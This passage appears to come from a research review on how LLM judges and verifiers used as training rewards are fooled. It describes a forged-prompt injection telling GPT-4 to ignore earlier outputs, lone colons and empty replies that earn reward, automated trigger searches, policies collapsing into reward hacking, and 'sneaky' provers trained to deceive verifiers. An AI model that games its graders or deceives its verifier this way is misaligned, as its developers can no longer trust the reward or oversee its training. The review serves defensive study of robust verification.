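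The phrases hardly helped when FlanT5-xl compared two texts instead of scoring one. The attacked text's average chance of winning rose from 50 percent to between 51 and 57 percent. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase is harder to find when it has to work against every possible rival text, and they recommend comparison as a defence. They also tried flagging texts with high perplexity, meaning those to which a language model assigns low probability. This caught most attacked texts, but between a fifth and almost half of the texts it flagged had not been attacked.

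Later that year, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that judging by comparison can also fail badly. In the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model. Zheng and colleagues submitted a "null model" that returned the same text every time. Plain requests for a high rating won less than 1 percent of comparisons. They then wrote a text that imitated the judge's own prompt. It contained an instruction to ignore the earlier outputs, a new request ("Output nothing"), and a list of two empty answers. GPT-4 treated the forged list as the real one and, because both answers were empty, picked the first, which carried the null model's label. This text won 76.8 percent of comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length. Adding a prefix found by random search raised the figure to 86.5 percent,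 compared with 57.5 percent for the best verified model at the time.

A policy in training would be unlikely to write a forged copy of a prompt it has never seen, but it could much more easily find the next weakness that researchers discovered.

### A colon instead of an answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to earn reward with empty responses. The judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, received the question, the policy's response and the reference answer, and replied YES or NO for a reward of 1 or 0. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, the trained policy replied only "Thought Process:" 94.26 percent of the time, and most of its other replies were similar openings. The judge marked about 90 percent of the 5,000 replies correct. The run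 included a small KL penalty, which did not prevent the collapse.

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten probes, each submitted as the entire response:

- a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon;
- "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution";
- the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution".

The questions came from five datasets. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain math problems, in increasing order of difficulty, while Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover many subjects. None of the probes answers the question, so every YES from a judge is a false positive.

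| Judge | Average rate | Highest rate | Probe and dataset with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
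| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |

Omni-Judge and General-Verifier, open models trained specifically to grade answers, did no better than some general-purpose models. A single judge's acceptance rate also varies widely with the dataset and the probe. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a lone colon on 53.6 percent of MATH problems but only 1 percent of Multi-subject questions. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87 percent of AIME problems and "Solution" on 0.1 percent. A developer who tries two or three probes on one dataset could easily mistake an unsafe judge for a safe one.

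Blocking a list of known phrases would not help much. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar to their English probes. One of them, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K problems.

### Why a judge might ignore the response

Larger judges were sometimes easier to fool. Across seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the false positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. But the smallest model is no use as a judge, because its agreement with human verdicts was only 0.10 on Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.80 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

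Zhao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for why judges of different sizes behave differently. The smallest model matches text literally, so it rejects almost anything that looks different. Slightly larger models detect vague similarity and accept too much. Mid-sized models compare the two answers properly. The largest models tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response. If those two match, the judge outputs YES regardless of what the policy wrote.

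The idea about the largest models has some support. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. In a separate test, they had the judge reason before giving its verdict and took a majority vote over five attempts. The table gives average false positive rates over the ten probes.

| Judge | Prompt | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Standard | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
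| | Without the question | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| | With reasoning and voting | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| | Without the question | 0.7% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| | With reasoning and voting | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |

Removing the question nearly eliminated the errors in mathematics. The results with reasoning also fit the explanation, though Zhao and colleagues do not make this argument. A judge that reasons has a chance to solve the problem, and its false positives were most common on the easiest dataset, where it would most often reach the reference answer by itself.

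Judges' attempts to solve the problem themselves cannot explain every false acceptance. Llama-3-70B accepted the probes on 89.1 percent of AIME problems, though it could hardly have solved them in its one-word replies. On NaturalReasoning, removing the question lowered Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for mathematics, but warn that in other subjects a judge often needs it to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

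### Triggers that a policy could write

Zhao and colleagues chose their ten probes by hand. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, automated the search while keeping to text that a language model would plausibly produce. Their method starts from the judge's own predictions:

1. Give the judge model a question and a cue that a solution follows, and take the 300 most probable first tokens.
2. Extend these strings one token at a time, keeping fewer at each length, down to the five most probable strings of seven tokens.
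3. Put each string into the full judging prompt as the response, next to the reference answer.
4. Compute F = z(No) − z(Yes), where z is the raw score the judge gives each possible verdict. Keep the string if F is negative, since the judge then says "Yes".
5. Repeat for 50 questions and rank the strings by how many questions they work on.

The resulting strings had perplexities between 1 and 100, compared with a million or more for strings found with gradients. This largely answers the objection that policies would never write the strings attackers find.

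Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose judges on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the strings fooled the judge on more than 90 percent of the problems. However, this counts every problem on which at least one string worked, and there were often hundreds of strings. On MATH, 936 strings together fooled Llama-3.3-70B on 99.85 percent of problems, while the best single string fooled it on 32.7 percent. Some judges were more vulnerable to a single string. "Okay," with its comma fooled Qwen3-30B on 50 to 87 percent of problems, depending on the dataset.

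These figures are also for responses that consist only of the string. In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues put each string after a wrong answer, such as "Therefore, 12." The rates below are averages over the four datasets, and a problem still counts toward the rate if any string works.

| Judge | String alone | String after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
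| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |

Most judges reject an explicit wrong answer, presumably because they can compare it with the reference. They are fooled mainly by responses that don't commit to an answer.

A policy can write such responses during training. Li and colleagues trained a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 500 MATH problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They repeated the run with ten random seeds and never showed the policy any of their strings. They counted a run as collapsed if at least 200 of its 8,000 outputs (2.5 percent) were false positives. This threshold is low, but the average run had 655 false positives. Five of the ten runs collapsed on MATH, and three of ten collapsed on GSM8K. In the worst GSM8K run, the judge wrongly approved 5,629 outputs.

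Li and colleagues' counts suggest that the policies converged mostly on empty responses, although they write that the policies converged on the kind of text their search had found. Of 13,190 false positives across both datasets, 88 percent were completely empty, and the search never tried an empty response. Only about 2 percent resembled the strings it found, such as repeated headers from a chat transcript. The search correctly indicated that the judge had weaknesses a policy could find, but it missed the one that policies used most.

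A policy can also get stuck producing empty outputs. When every output in a group is empty, they all receive the same reward, so training cannot move the policy back towards real answers.

A more capable policy, with 7 billion parameters, relied on these errors less. Its three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for collapse. The weakness of the small policy therefore probably exaggerates the problem, as it did in the experiments on process reward models. But competence alone does not prevent collapse, since the 7-billion-parameter policy in Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed almost completely.

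### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the weakness by training on examples of it. They started with 160,000 existing judgments and added 20,000 responses from GPT-4o-mini, each labelled NO and cut off after its first sentence, which typically restates what the problem asks for. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data to produce Master-RM. Its false positive rate on the ten probes averaged 0.1 percent and never exceeded 2.9 percent, although none of the probes appeared in the added data. Its agreement with human verdicts was 0.90, as high as GPT-4o's.

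The truncated answers explain only part of Master-RM's robustness. An earlier judge, built from the same Qwen2.5-7B and trained only on the original 160,000 judgments, was already fooled just 1.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.6 percent for the untrained model. The gap between the two trained judges nearly disappears on the strings that Li and colleagues found. Averaged over their four datasets, at least one string fooled Master-RM on 5.8 percent of problems and the earlier judge on 6.2 percent. Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only on fixed sets of responses and report no training run that used its judgments as the reward.

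Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B as a judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the other half were a mix of ordinary wrong answers and the strings they had found. With the retrained judge, none of the ten MATH runs or ten GSM8K runs collapsed. On MATH, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the share of truly correct outputs rose from 15.4 to 19.0 percent. Approvals of empty outputs almost disappeared, even though the retraining strings did not include the empty response.

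The retrained judge still had weaknesses. Li and colleagues repeated their search with a new random seed on two other models and obtained 3,954 new strings. On 10.25 percent of problems, at least one of these strings fooled the retrained judge, compared with 0.4 percent for strings held out from the first search. A 500-step run with a tiny policy did not find these remaining errors, but a longer run with a stronger policy might.

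The results of retraining also depend on the mix of examples. For Omni-Judge, sampling from the strings without regard to their type did not help. Strings from other model families fooled it on 30.4 percent of problems before retraining and 32.3 percent after. One type, which imitates the markers of a chat transcript, dominated the training strings. Giving nine types equal weight reduced the rate to 10 percent.

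General-Verifier's failure in training was the least expected result. In the offline tests, the strings fooled it on less than 4 percent of problems in every dataset, the best result of any judge. But when Li and colleagues used it as the reward, all five runs collapsed, and about half of all outputs were false positives. General-Verifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and when a response stopped short of an answer, it supplied one in that reasoning and then approved the response. This is close to the self-solving that Zhao and colleagues suspected in large judges, which the offline tests had hardly covered.

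### The more accurate verifier gave worse training

Developers usually choose a verifier by its accuracy on a labelled set of ordinary responses. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether this accuracy is a good guide. They compared rule-based verifiers with two kinds of learned ones: generative verifiers, which write out reasoning before a verdict, and discriminative verifiers, which give the verdict directly.

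The rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14 percent of correct ones, and more when a stronger model had written them. Huang and colleagues therefore built hybrids, in which a learned verifier rechecks the answers the rules reject. One hybrid used an unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and another used the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the answers the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the model accepted from 49 to 62 percent, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68 to 73 percent.

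They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each verifier on up to three datasets. The table gives the best checkpoint's accuracy. The first two columns show the average over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Verifier | DeepScaleR (maths) | Skywork-OR1 (maths) | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
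| Rules + reasoning model as it was | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules + fine-tuned reasoning model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules + General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate but led to worse training results. In the science run, the policy ended slightly below the 36.4 it scored before training. On DeepScaleR, the verifier reward jumped after about 450 steps, while the reward from GPT-4o, which served as the oracle, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish.

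Huang and colleagues had measured accuracy on answers from competent models, which rarely answer with a lone bracket, so the test included almost no outputs of the kind that later mattered. When they tested the verifiers on 13 kinds of junk answer, they found that fine-tuning had made some weaknesses worse. The success rate of lone symbols and similar near-empty answers rose from 23.6 to 29.5 percent, and for prefixes asserting that the answer is correct, it rose from 21.7 to 35.0 percent. The success rate of gibberish fell from 20.8 to 10.6 percent, but the policy still exploited it.

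It is therefore unclear why the policy exploited only one of two verifiers with such similar weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the original model. Differences between the prompts may also have contributed. In the offline tests, the original model received only the two answers, with an instruction to reject nonsense, while the fine-tuned model also received the question. If the training runs used these prompts too, the comparison does not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of showing the question, which Zhao and colleagues found to be large.

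General-Verifier improved all three runs by Huang and colleagues, but all five runs that Li and colleagues trained with it collapsed. The difference is probably due to the set-up. Huang and colleagues checked each answer with rules first, gave the verifier only the extracted final answer, and used a much larger policy. Li and colleagues gave the verifier whole responses, including unfinished ones.

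### Reasoning judges and direct verdicts

xVerify-3B, the discriminative verifier that Huang and colleagues tested most fully, accepted about 1 percent or less of the main kinds of junk answer, while the generative verifiers accepted up to 77.9 percent of some kinds. In a training run with xVerify-3B, the verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's, and the policy scored 21.7 percent on AIME 2024, slightly above the best of the other DeepScaleR runs.

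Huang and colleagues give two reasons why generative verifiers might be easier to fool than discriminative ones. A generative verifier writes its reasoning before its verdict, and a confident prefix in the response can steer that reasoning. A discriminative verifier is trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones, which pushes it more strongly to ignore style than training to produce long text would.

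The first reason cannot fully explain these failures, because most of the judges that Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues fooled replied with a single word and wrote no reasoning. The three studies suggest that training on labelled verdicts and giving a verdict directly matter in combination. The judges that were hardest to fool, Master-RM, its predecessor and xVerify, had both features. General-purpose models that replied directly were often easy to fool, and so were trained judges that wrote out an explanation, such as Omni-Judge and General-Verifier. These judges also differ in their base models and training data, so this pattern is not a controlled result.

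Using a verifier that doesn't reason has a drawback. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that generative reward models handle datasets unlike their training data better than discriminative ones do. That claim concerns outputs that are unfamiliar but not adversarial, so it does not contradict Huang and colleagues. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based verifier is highly important in training when answers are harder to check. A small discriminative verifier may resist junk but still misjudge a complicated expression.

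### Which judges the tests covered

The judges in these experiments are old by the field's standards. The 2024 attacks targeted models up to GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1 and the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4, and the newest judges Li and colleagues attacked were Qwen3 models from July 2025. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, still cite GPT-4o and o1 for the rates on single symbols and opening phrases. These rates should not be read as estimates for the models that developers use as judges in late 2026.

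Existing results give limited grounds for assuming that newer models are better at noticing empty responses, though they may well be. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tried 15 attacks on ten judges and found no model family that was robust throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 is a year newer than GPT-4o but had nearly the same average rate on the ten probes and a higher worst case. If large judges err because they solve the problem themselves, more capable judges could make that error more often, unless they also become better at following the instruction to compare.

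## The case that a verifier can learn to withstand a dishonest prover

Most of the judges that accepted lone colons and empty replies had learned from outputs that nobody had written to deceive them. A verifier that trains against a deceiver might do better. The main reason to expect this comes from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier gets reliable answers from a strong prover that it cannot trust. However convincing the prover sounds, the verifier accepts a claim only if it passes checks that a false claim would probably fail.

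*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* gives a classic example with two graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The prover claims that the graphs differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of this that a fast program could check. The verifier can still test the claim:

1. Secretly pick one of the two graphs at random.
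2. Shuffle the labels of its points and send the result to the prover.
3. Ask which graph it came from.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy matches both, and even an all-powerful prover can only guess, with a 50 percent chance of being right. Each round halves the chance that a false claim goes undetected, so the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is below one in a thousand. The verifier only needs to keep its random choices secret, and never has to work out for itself whether the graphs differ.

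Conversations like this greatly extend what a weak verifier can check. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier can use them to check the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, even if solving it would take an enormous amount of time.

The guarantee depends on each check having a known chance of catching a false claim, whatever the prover does. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this idea to people who review a language model's answers. Suppose the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If there is a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/J, however well the model argues. A language model can do the checking only if somebody can bound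 its chance of passing a false claim for every strategy the prover might use.

A hand-written protocol has such a bound, but someone has to design a new one for each kind of problem, and the prover has to be able to follow it. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* includes 40 tasks in which a model must prove a true claim, most of them over several rounds of questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on 21 on average, and the weaker GPT-5.6-Terra on about 9. Each model failed seven or eight tasks despite finding the right method, for example because it broke the rules of the exchange. It would be convenient if networks could learn a protocol by themselves.

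### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, had two neural networks learn a protocol by playing a game. For each yes-or-no problem x, the prover sends a message z, and the verifier gives a probability for each answer. Training lowers two losses, averaged over many problems:

verifier's loss = −log p(correct answer | x, z)

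prover's loss = −log p(yes | x, z)

The prover always argues for "yes", whether or not it is correct. If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the prover's loss is 0.11 either way. The verifier's loss is also 0.11 when "yes" is correct, but it rises to 2.30 when "no" is correct, so the players cooperate in the first case and compete in the second.

Each player in this game moves by choosing its network's weights. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders in which the prover moves, the verifier moves, and the players learn the problem. For each order, they asked whether the equilibria, where neither player gains by changing its strategy, are complete and sound protocols.

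| Order | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The players learn the problem before the verifier moves (four orders) | Trivial verifier |
| The prover moves, then the verifier, then they learn the problem | Flooding |
| Both move at once, then they learn the problem | Failed coordination |
| The verifier moves before the prover and before they learn the problem (two orders) | Nothing |

If the verifier has the problem and its answer when it chooses its weights, it can choose a network that always gives that answer. This trivial verifier has zero loss and doesn't need the prover, but it has learned nothing about checking other problems.

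*Flooding.* A prover that commits first does best by sending uninformative messages. Suppose half the claims are false. If the messages reveal the truth, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of zero on every false claim, and the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

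When the prover and verifier move simultaneously, they can fail to coordinate. A complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores every message. The prover then gains nothing by sending useful messages, and as long as the messages are useless, the verifier gains nothing by reading them.

None of this happens when the verifier commits first and learns the problem afterwards. Anil and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that a pair of strategies is then an equilibrium if and only if it forms a complete and sound protocol, assuming at least one complete and sound verifier is available. That verifier has zero loss, because the prover can convince it of every true claim and of no false one. A flawed verifier always has some loss. If it is incomplete, there is a true claim that no message can prove to it. If it is unsound, some message makes it accept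 a false claim, and the prover, which moves later, will send that message. A flawed verifier could therefore lower its loss by switching to the complete and sound one, so it can't be part of an equilibrium.

The order of moves matters because it penalizes the verifier for every mistake a prover could find, not only for mistakes on the outputs in a dataset.

### Two small tasks

Anil and colleagues first tried the game on a task called the binary erasure channel. The prover receives a bit, 0 or 1, and sends one token, which can be 0, 1 or one of several blanks. The verifier receives only the token and has to name the bit, while the prover's goal is always to make it answer 1. The prover cannot send token 1 when the bit is 0, or token 0 when the bit is 1, so token 1 proves that the bit is 1.

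Training works here because the blanks gradually lose their value. Let a be the probability that the prover sends token 1 when the bit is 1, and b the probability that it sends token 0 when the bit is 0. If both bits are equally common, the share of blanks that come from a 1 is

(1 − a) / (2 − a − b)

A verifier that has adapted to the prover answers 1 to a blank with roughly this probability, which is 50 percent when a and b are both 0.5. When the bit is 1, token 1 convinces the verifier more reliably than a blank does, so training raises a. When the bit is 0, a blank works better than token 0, so training lowers b. Once a reaches 0.9 and b falls to 0.1, a blank succeeds only 10 percent of the time. In the end, the prover always sends token 1 when it can, and the verifier answers 1 only when it receives token 1.

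Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches this result if every allowed token starts with nonzero probability and the verifier learns much faster than the prover. If the prover leads and accounts for the verifier's reaction, gradient descent trains the prover to send only blanks.

The other task, FindThePlus, uses 10-by-10 images of red and blue pixels. Each image contains one plus sign, three pixels wide, and the prover always argues that it is blue. The verifier can look only at parts of the image. The prover sends it 32 numbers, which the verifier's network converts into places to look. During training, the prover learned to send the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim.

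### Attacking a frozen verifier

High accuracy during training doesn't prove that a verifier checks anything. The prover's messages may contain some pattern that reveals when its claim is false, and a different prover's messages might not. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier's weights and attacked it in two ways. They continued to train the prover against it, and they adjusted the messages directly to make the verifier more likely to answer "yes". For comparison, they attacked verifiers that had trained with a cooperative prover, which always argued for the correct answer. The table gives the share of false claims that each verifier rejected.

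| Task | Attack | Verifier trained in the game | Verifier trained with a cooperative prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary erasure channel | Further prover training | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| | Optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Further prover training | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| | Optimised messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

All the verifiers still accepted every true claim. (Anil and colleagues' column headings call these figures precision, but a verifier that accepts everything on a balanced test has a precision of 0.5, not 0. Their captions use the correct term, specificity.)

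The verifiers trained with cooperative provers accepted every false claim. Presumably they had learned to take the answer directly from the prover's message, which works as long as the prover is honest.

The perfect scores in the other column are partly due to selection. In the erasure task, training continued until the frozen verifier passed the test. In FindThePlus, performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues report the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. Training can produce a robust verifier, but these results don't show how often it does. The attack on the messages also starts its search from what the prover would have sent, so it could miss a very different message that would fool the verifier.

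### Helpful and sneaky language models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI brought the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Their prover writes solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller verifier scores them. Both models come from the GPT-4 family. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, with the same kind of loss as a reward model. Its training data mix solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
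2. The prover also starts from its original weights and trains by reinforcement learning against the new verifier. Its prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky, and the sneaky version asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
3. The new prover's solutions go into the verifier's data for the next round.

This differs from simply retraining a reward model on known attacks, because the opponent keeps looking for new ones.

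The prover's reward depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch. A solution fits the prover's role if the prover is helpful and the solution is correct, or if the prover is sneaky and the solution is wrong.

reward = V′ if the solution fits the role and V′ is above zero

reward = −V′ if it does not fit the role and V′ is above zero

reward = −1 if V′ is zero or below

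Suppose a helpful prover writes a wrong solution with a V′ of 0.5 and a correct one with a V′ of −0.2. The wrong solution gets a reward of −0.5 and the correct one gets −1. This departs from the theory, which assumes that a solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't.

The researchers also tried a reward that follows the theory more closely, but it worked worse. The helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could probably tell them apart without checking the mathematics. With the first reward, the styles were also easy to distinguish in early rounds, but by the last round a small network trained to tell them apart did little better than chance.

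### How long the verifier held out

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training three kinds of new prover against frozen verifiers from different rounds. Two were sneaky provers with the two rewards just described. The third only maximised the verifier's score, as a policy does in ordinary training against a reward model.

A verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute was fooled only in the first round. After that, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier ten times smaller could still be fooled until round 4. Verifiers from later rounds were also better at best-of-n selection when half the solutions were correct.

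This result is much better than the rapid collapse that Tiwari and colleagues saw with a process reward model. The comparison is loose, though, because the OpenAI prover, unlike their small policy, was already fairly good at its problems and could raise its score by solving them.

The verifiers also faced a narrow range of attackers. Kirchner and colleagues relax soundness by requiring a verifier to resist only provers of the same kind as the helpful one. All their attackers were the same language model with different rewards and a limited number of steps. They acknowledge that a fuller test would include other common attacks, such as those that use the verifier's gradients.

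In a separate experiment, they trained verifiers only against provers that maximised the verifier's score. Over successive rounds, these verifiers generally held out longer against that attack, but only sometimes became more resistant to the two kinds of sneaky prover.

The relative sizes of the prover and verifier also affected the result. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and one solution to a problem about people's ages ended with a man paying 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds of training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, though they don't rule out poorly chosen training settings.

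As the verifiers improved, the sneaky solutions became subtler. An early one answered a question about lemonade sales with speculation about the seller's motives. In a later one, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution adds up the areas correctly. Its only error is dividing 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three.

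### Whether people can check the solutions

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) is mainly about legibility, meaning how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is right. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover only to get correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually unintelligible. The paper reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

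The helpful prover from the game did better. In the main study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with up to 45 seconds for each solution. They judged solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately, and by the end they did as well as on the original model's solutions.

However, the wrong solutions in this study were the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes. The only evidence on how people handle sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, whose accuracy fell in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. If the solutions themselves caused the decline, the prover learned to write errors that people find harder to spot, even as the verifier became harder to fool. Hammond and Adam-Day, who developed a more general version of the game in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, warn that training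 powerful models to mislead a verifier could also help them manipulate people.

The game improved legibility, but it raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report final accuracies of 60 percent for the game and 80 percent for training on correctness alone.

Kim and Lee avoided this loss by separating the two jobs, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One model, the solver, learns only to find the right answer. Another, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator tries to make wrong answers convincing.

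| Model | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time. Kim and Lee point out that the ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which is only weak evidence that the verifier became more robust.

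### Rare mistakes

The theorems describe equilibria, but nothing guarantees that training will reach one. Kirchner and colleagues say that training the two players in turn can at best find an approximate, local equilibrium. Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave in unexpected ways.

The theorem of Anil and colleagues covers only provers that always send the same message for the same problem, and verifiers that choose at random among fixed yes-or-no rules. Hammond and Adam-Day found that without these restrictions, a verifier-first equilibrium need not be a valid proof system, and vice versa.

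Training a verifier to minimise its average loss can select the wrong one. Suppose verifier A accepts each false claim with a probability of 10 percent. Verifier B rejects 99 out of every 100 false claims with certainty but accepts the remaining one 99 percent of the time. On false claims, A's average loss is 0.105 and B's is 0.046, so training would select B. Yet A is the better basis for a proof, because a prover that knows which false claims B accepts can fool it almost every time. If A can repeat its check independently, a false claim passes three times in a row with a probability of only 0.1 percent.

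Hammond and Adam-Day solve this in theory by using each player's loss on the worst problem instead of the average. They prove that the approximate verifier-first equilibria of the new game are exactly the valid proof systems, if one exists. In practice, a developer can't measure the worst case over all problems. Hammond and Adam-Day show that ordinary training is enough if the problems are regular in certain ways, and that a developer can also add an adversary that picks the hardest problems.

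### Asking the prover questions

In the games of Anil and colleagues and of Kirchner and colleagues, the prover sends a message and the verifier judges it. Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions. They tested this on pairs of small graphs, using a verifier too limited to tell by itself whether two graphs matched. It learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly when it and the prover could each send several messages, but it gained nothing from a single message from the prover. The exchange helps because the verifier can name a point in one graph, and the prover then has to find a similar point in the other.

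Giving the verifier another prover to question should help in theory, because the verifier can then check a much larger class of problems. In this experiment, adding the prover removed the benefit, probably because the protocol was harder to learn.

They also tried the game on Python programs, with GPT-4o as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The versions in which the verifier could question one or two provers raised its accuracy by about 11 percent over a verifier trained alone. An improved training method raised the lone verifier's accuracy considerably, so part of its original disadvantage came from how it had been trained. Most versions of the game also reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts, which is closer to what soundness requires.

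Questioning is less effective if the prover can adapt its answers to everything the verifier has asked so far. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a hand-designed protocol in which the verifier returns the prover to an earlier state before asking a different question, so the prover never learns what the other questions were. An honest prover always convinces the verifier, and a cheating one succeeds with a probability of at most one third, even with unlimited computing power. If the verifier runs the protocol ten times and requires a pass each time, a cheating prover's chance falls below one in 50,000. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier does not rewind, which could be a problem with agents that can write files.

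More questions help only if the verifier can recognise a bad answer. *Trust but Verify* describes the ideal case: if a false claim survives each round of questions with probability q, it survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. With q at 0.5, ten rounds reduce the risk to about 0.1 percent. But when the verifier lacks the necessary knowledge, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam, q is close to 1 and further rounds barely reduce the risk. Training against a deceiver may teach a verifier where to look, but it can't make up for missing knowledge.

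### Where the labels come from

All these training games need known answers, both to teach the verifier which solutions to reject and to check that a sneaky prover's solution is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues had an answer for every training problem, although some of the synthetic answers may have been incorrect. They expect the method to be less useful where answers are too expensive to collect, unless a verifier trained on other subjects also works there, which they did not test.

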